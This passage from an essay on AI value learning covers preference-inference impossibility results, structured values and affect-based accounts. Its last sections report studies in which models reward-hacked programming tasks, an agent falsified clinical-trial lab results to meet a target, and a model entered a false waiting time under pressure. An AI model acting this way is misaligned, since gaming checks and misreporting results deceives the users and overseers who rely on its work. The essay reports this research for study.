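Under that planner, the mother wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In a second degenerate account, she wants to do everything she does, including dropping the teapot. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. All three accounts predict her behaviour perfectly.

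The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any compatible pair must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to that program, so they are close to the minimum length.

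An account that her friends would accept needs more detail, such as how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If, to use invented figures, a degenerate account adds 100 bits to the description of her behaviour and a sensible one adds 10,000, a robot whose prior halves with every added bit would favour the degenerate account by 2^9,900 to 1. No observation could change those odds, because both accounts predict the same actions.

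The part of the argument about sensible accounts is informal, as Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge. If the brain separates goals from planning, the shortest program for the mother's behaviour might already contain that division, which might make the sensible account nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't distinguish it from an account in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest, because the two differ by little more than a double negation.

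Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, according to an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Asking the mother doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour, and the planner that ignores its input would also produce the words "I'd like tea".

A wrong choice can lead to a very large loss. If the robot hasn't ruled out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss.

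### What has to be added

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about people's goals or rationality that it cannot derive from observation alone. A designer could assume that β is positive, so that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This rules out the mirror image, but it makes the robot misread the three-year-olds. Assuming that β is constant lets the robot compare how strong preferences are. A designer could also measure how a person plans when their goal is known. If the grandfather is trying to win at chess, his moves show how far he looks ahead, and the robot could assume that he plans his shopping in the same way.

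These assumptions require little or no data, because the designer can write each of them in a sentence. Even a million hours of video wouldn't confirm any of them. In the chess example, the recordings of the grandfather's shopping don't show whether the assumption is true.

One reply is that people regularly infer what others want by watching what they do. If a guest puts salt in his tea, for example, we assume he meant to add sugar. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, but their result applies to human observers too. They conclude that if people's judgments about one another often agree, people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

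An AI might be able to learn these assumptions from text. A language model is trained on many explanations of why somebody did something, and the people who wrote them had already applied the assumptions. The designers could then add an instruction as short as "interpret people the way they interpret one another", but they would still have to decide whose interpretations to use. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other research in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

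The choice of assumption also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose the robot slips a drug into the mother's tea, and afterwards she asks for coffee all day. Her behaviour fits two explanations. She may be as rational as before and have always wanted coffee when drugged, or her wants may be unchanged and the robot has forced her to act against them. The appendix proposes that an AI overrides someone's preferences when it leads them to act in ways that score badly by their own reward function. A robot can apply this test only after it has settled on a reward function for that person. The test also has no natural baseline, so failing to make the mother perfectly rational would count as overriding her too.

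### Inferring one value from another

Most of what people value never shows in their actions. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he strongly prefers not to find one there. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalisation problem. Statistical methods solve it for music, so Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. They work less well for highly personal situations, and for unprecedented events there is nothing to generalise from.

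His answer is that people's values have a structure. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom either, although he knows nothing about this person's behaviour. He infers it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. In the same way, someone called Miriam values a vaccination because she values not having the flu. Slightly simplified, the value of an outcome *o* is

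$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid \neg o)\big]\,\big[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\big],$$

where *r*(*o*) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, *xᵢ* are other outcomes it affects, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine will reduce her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and rates having the flu 50 points below not having it. The vaccination is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 points to her. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

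An ordinary utility function can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it prevents flu. A robot that watched her get the injection might conclude that she values vaccination for its own sake and book her another for next week. If the robot could represent that she values some things as means to others, it could infer that she values her health, and from that it could infer a great deal about her attitude to other things, such as handrails, smoke alarms and spoiled milk.

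This could greatly reduce the amount of behaviour a robot needs to see, because a few basic values and a good world-model would yield thousands of other values. But the proposal doesn't remove the ambiguity in Mindermann and Armstrong's result, because it assumes that people pursue what they value. The formula is linear, so flipping the sign of every *r* flips the sign of every *V*, and a robot that started with the wrong sign would derive a complete and consistent set of wrong values.

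The robot also needs to know what people believe. Someone who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. If the robot already knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when the value itself depends on a false belief, as with a smoker who would stop if he knew what smoking does to his health.

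### Looking for values in the brain

If a person's behaviour fits too many accounts of what they value, a designer could define values by what happens inside the person. Sotala does this with a distinction from reinforcement learning. A reward is what a learner receives now, while the value of a situation is the reward the learner can expect afterwards. A boiling kettle isn't rewarding in itself, but it has value for someone who usually gets tea soon after.

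He suggests that human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards. He also suggests that the brain stores the value of these concepts at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. Affect has roughly the properties this would require. It spreads from one concept to others that lead to it, so someone with a fear of snakes may come to dread an invitation to the zoo. It also changes with need. Rats normally dislike intensely salty water but like it when their bodies lack salt.

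A value learner built on this idea would first find out what rewards a person, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible futures. Before acting, it would check its plan against the same map. If rewriting the person's brain would violate their values, the AI may not do it. Sotala would allow an AI to nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided that the nudging is acceptable by their present values.

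The proposal goes beyond behaviour, since a physical signature of liking could distinguish a mother who enjoys her tea from one who perversely avoids coffee. It still makes a normative assumption by choosing liking over wanting. The two depend on separate brain processes, and a person can want something without liking it, as happens in addiction. Sotala chooses liking because it seems closer to what matters to people, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also concedes that the framework is not specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher aims. A household robot would also have a practical problem, because it can see faces and hear voices but cannot observe affect directly.

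### Knowing and caring

Many people who work on alignment think that a sufficiently capable system will largely learn what people are and what they want just by correcting its failed predictions. They think the hard part is making the system care about what people want.

The reply is that an AI's goal has to refer to some concept in its world-model, and a good model contains several that could serve. The robot may have separate, accurate concepts of what the mother wants, what she asks for and what would make her press "approve". Training that rewards the robot for pleasing her will usually fit all three. Greater intelligence makes each concept more accurate but doesn't determine which one becomes the goal. A concept also can't become the target if the AI acquires it after its designers can no longer change its goals.

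*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* considers whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, should make value alignment look easier than researchers such as Yudkowsky and Soares had thought. The post does not claim that they expected AIs to misunderstand human values. It distinguishes an AI that understands those values internally from a function that people can consult about the value of any outcome. A model that answers moral questions sensibly is closer to such a function. That seems like real progress since *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky described the central problem as communicating boundaries like that of "good". But sensible answers about familiar outcomes don't show how the model would rate the strange outcomes that a powerful search would find, or whether its ratings match what people would want after long reflection.

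There is less evidence about how well models represent a particular person's values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models and 55 people dilemmas based on requests for advice on Reddit. The models' choices were almost perfectly correlated with one another, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The researchers did not ask the models to predict anyone's choices, but the results suggest that a robot should not treat a model's own choice as a forecast of the mother's. Answers to a values questionnaire also correlated only weakly with choices, at 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models. A value learner that used both a person's answers and their choices would therefore have two conflicting sources.

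*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that the stated values of six language models matched their actions poorly, and that the size of the mismatch varied by culture and topic. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that an agent, which is a model together with the software that lets it act, can show different values from the model alone. A robot's answers in conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in the kitchen.

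These studies compare what models state with what they choose, while METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) looks more directly at whether models know what a user wants. Models from several developers, now superseded, cheated on programming tasks to get high scores. When METR asked one of them, o3, ten times whether a particular plan of this kind fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably claimed that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

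The gap varies between models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on simulated office tasks in which an honest result would miss a target. In one task, a clinical trial needed 50 patients and only 30 qualified, and an agent altered the laboratory results of the other 25. The rate of serious violations ranged from 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. The other eleven models each had at least one, and seven of them later judged at least 82% of their own violations unethical. The judges were language models, with no human check, and a model that later judges its conduct unethical may not have made that judgment while it was acting.

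Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, comes closer to separating knowledge from motivation. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average waiting time. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 earns a bonus that will save her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest figure when asked which option Dana should choose. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials.

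In the scenarios selected for analysis, this model took the action it had judged wrong 19% of the time under the pressure and 10% of the time without it. Reblitz-Richardson chose these scenarios partly by how the model had acted, so the 19% is not a general rate. The margin of error for the difference just reaches zero. A finer measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, shows a smaller but clearer difference.

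The most informative comparison is between two models that started from the same pretrained weights, so they had learned the same things from the same text. Meta's version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which another organisation trained further in its own way. This suggests that later training determines whether a model acts on its judgment, and that more unlabelled text alone would not have closed the gap.

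Reasoning first may help, but the results conflict. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' dialogue still departed from their stated values after explicit reasoning, and that checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning. In Reblitz-Richardson's multiple-choice scenarios, reasoning about the stakes moved both models that had the gap towards their own judgment. But when he tried cases in which obeying a written rule would harm someone who was not present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule and away from the option that protected that person.
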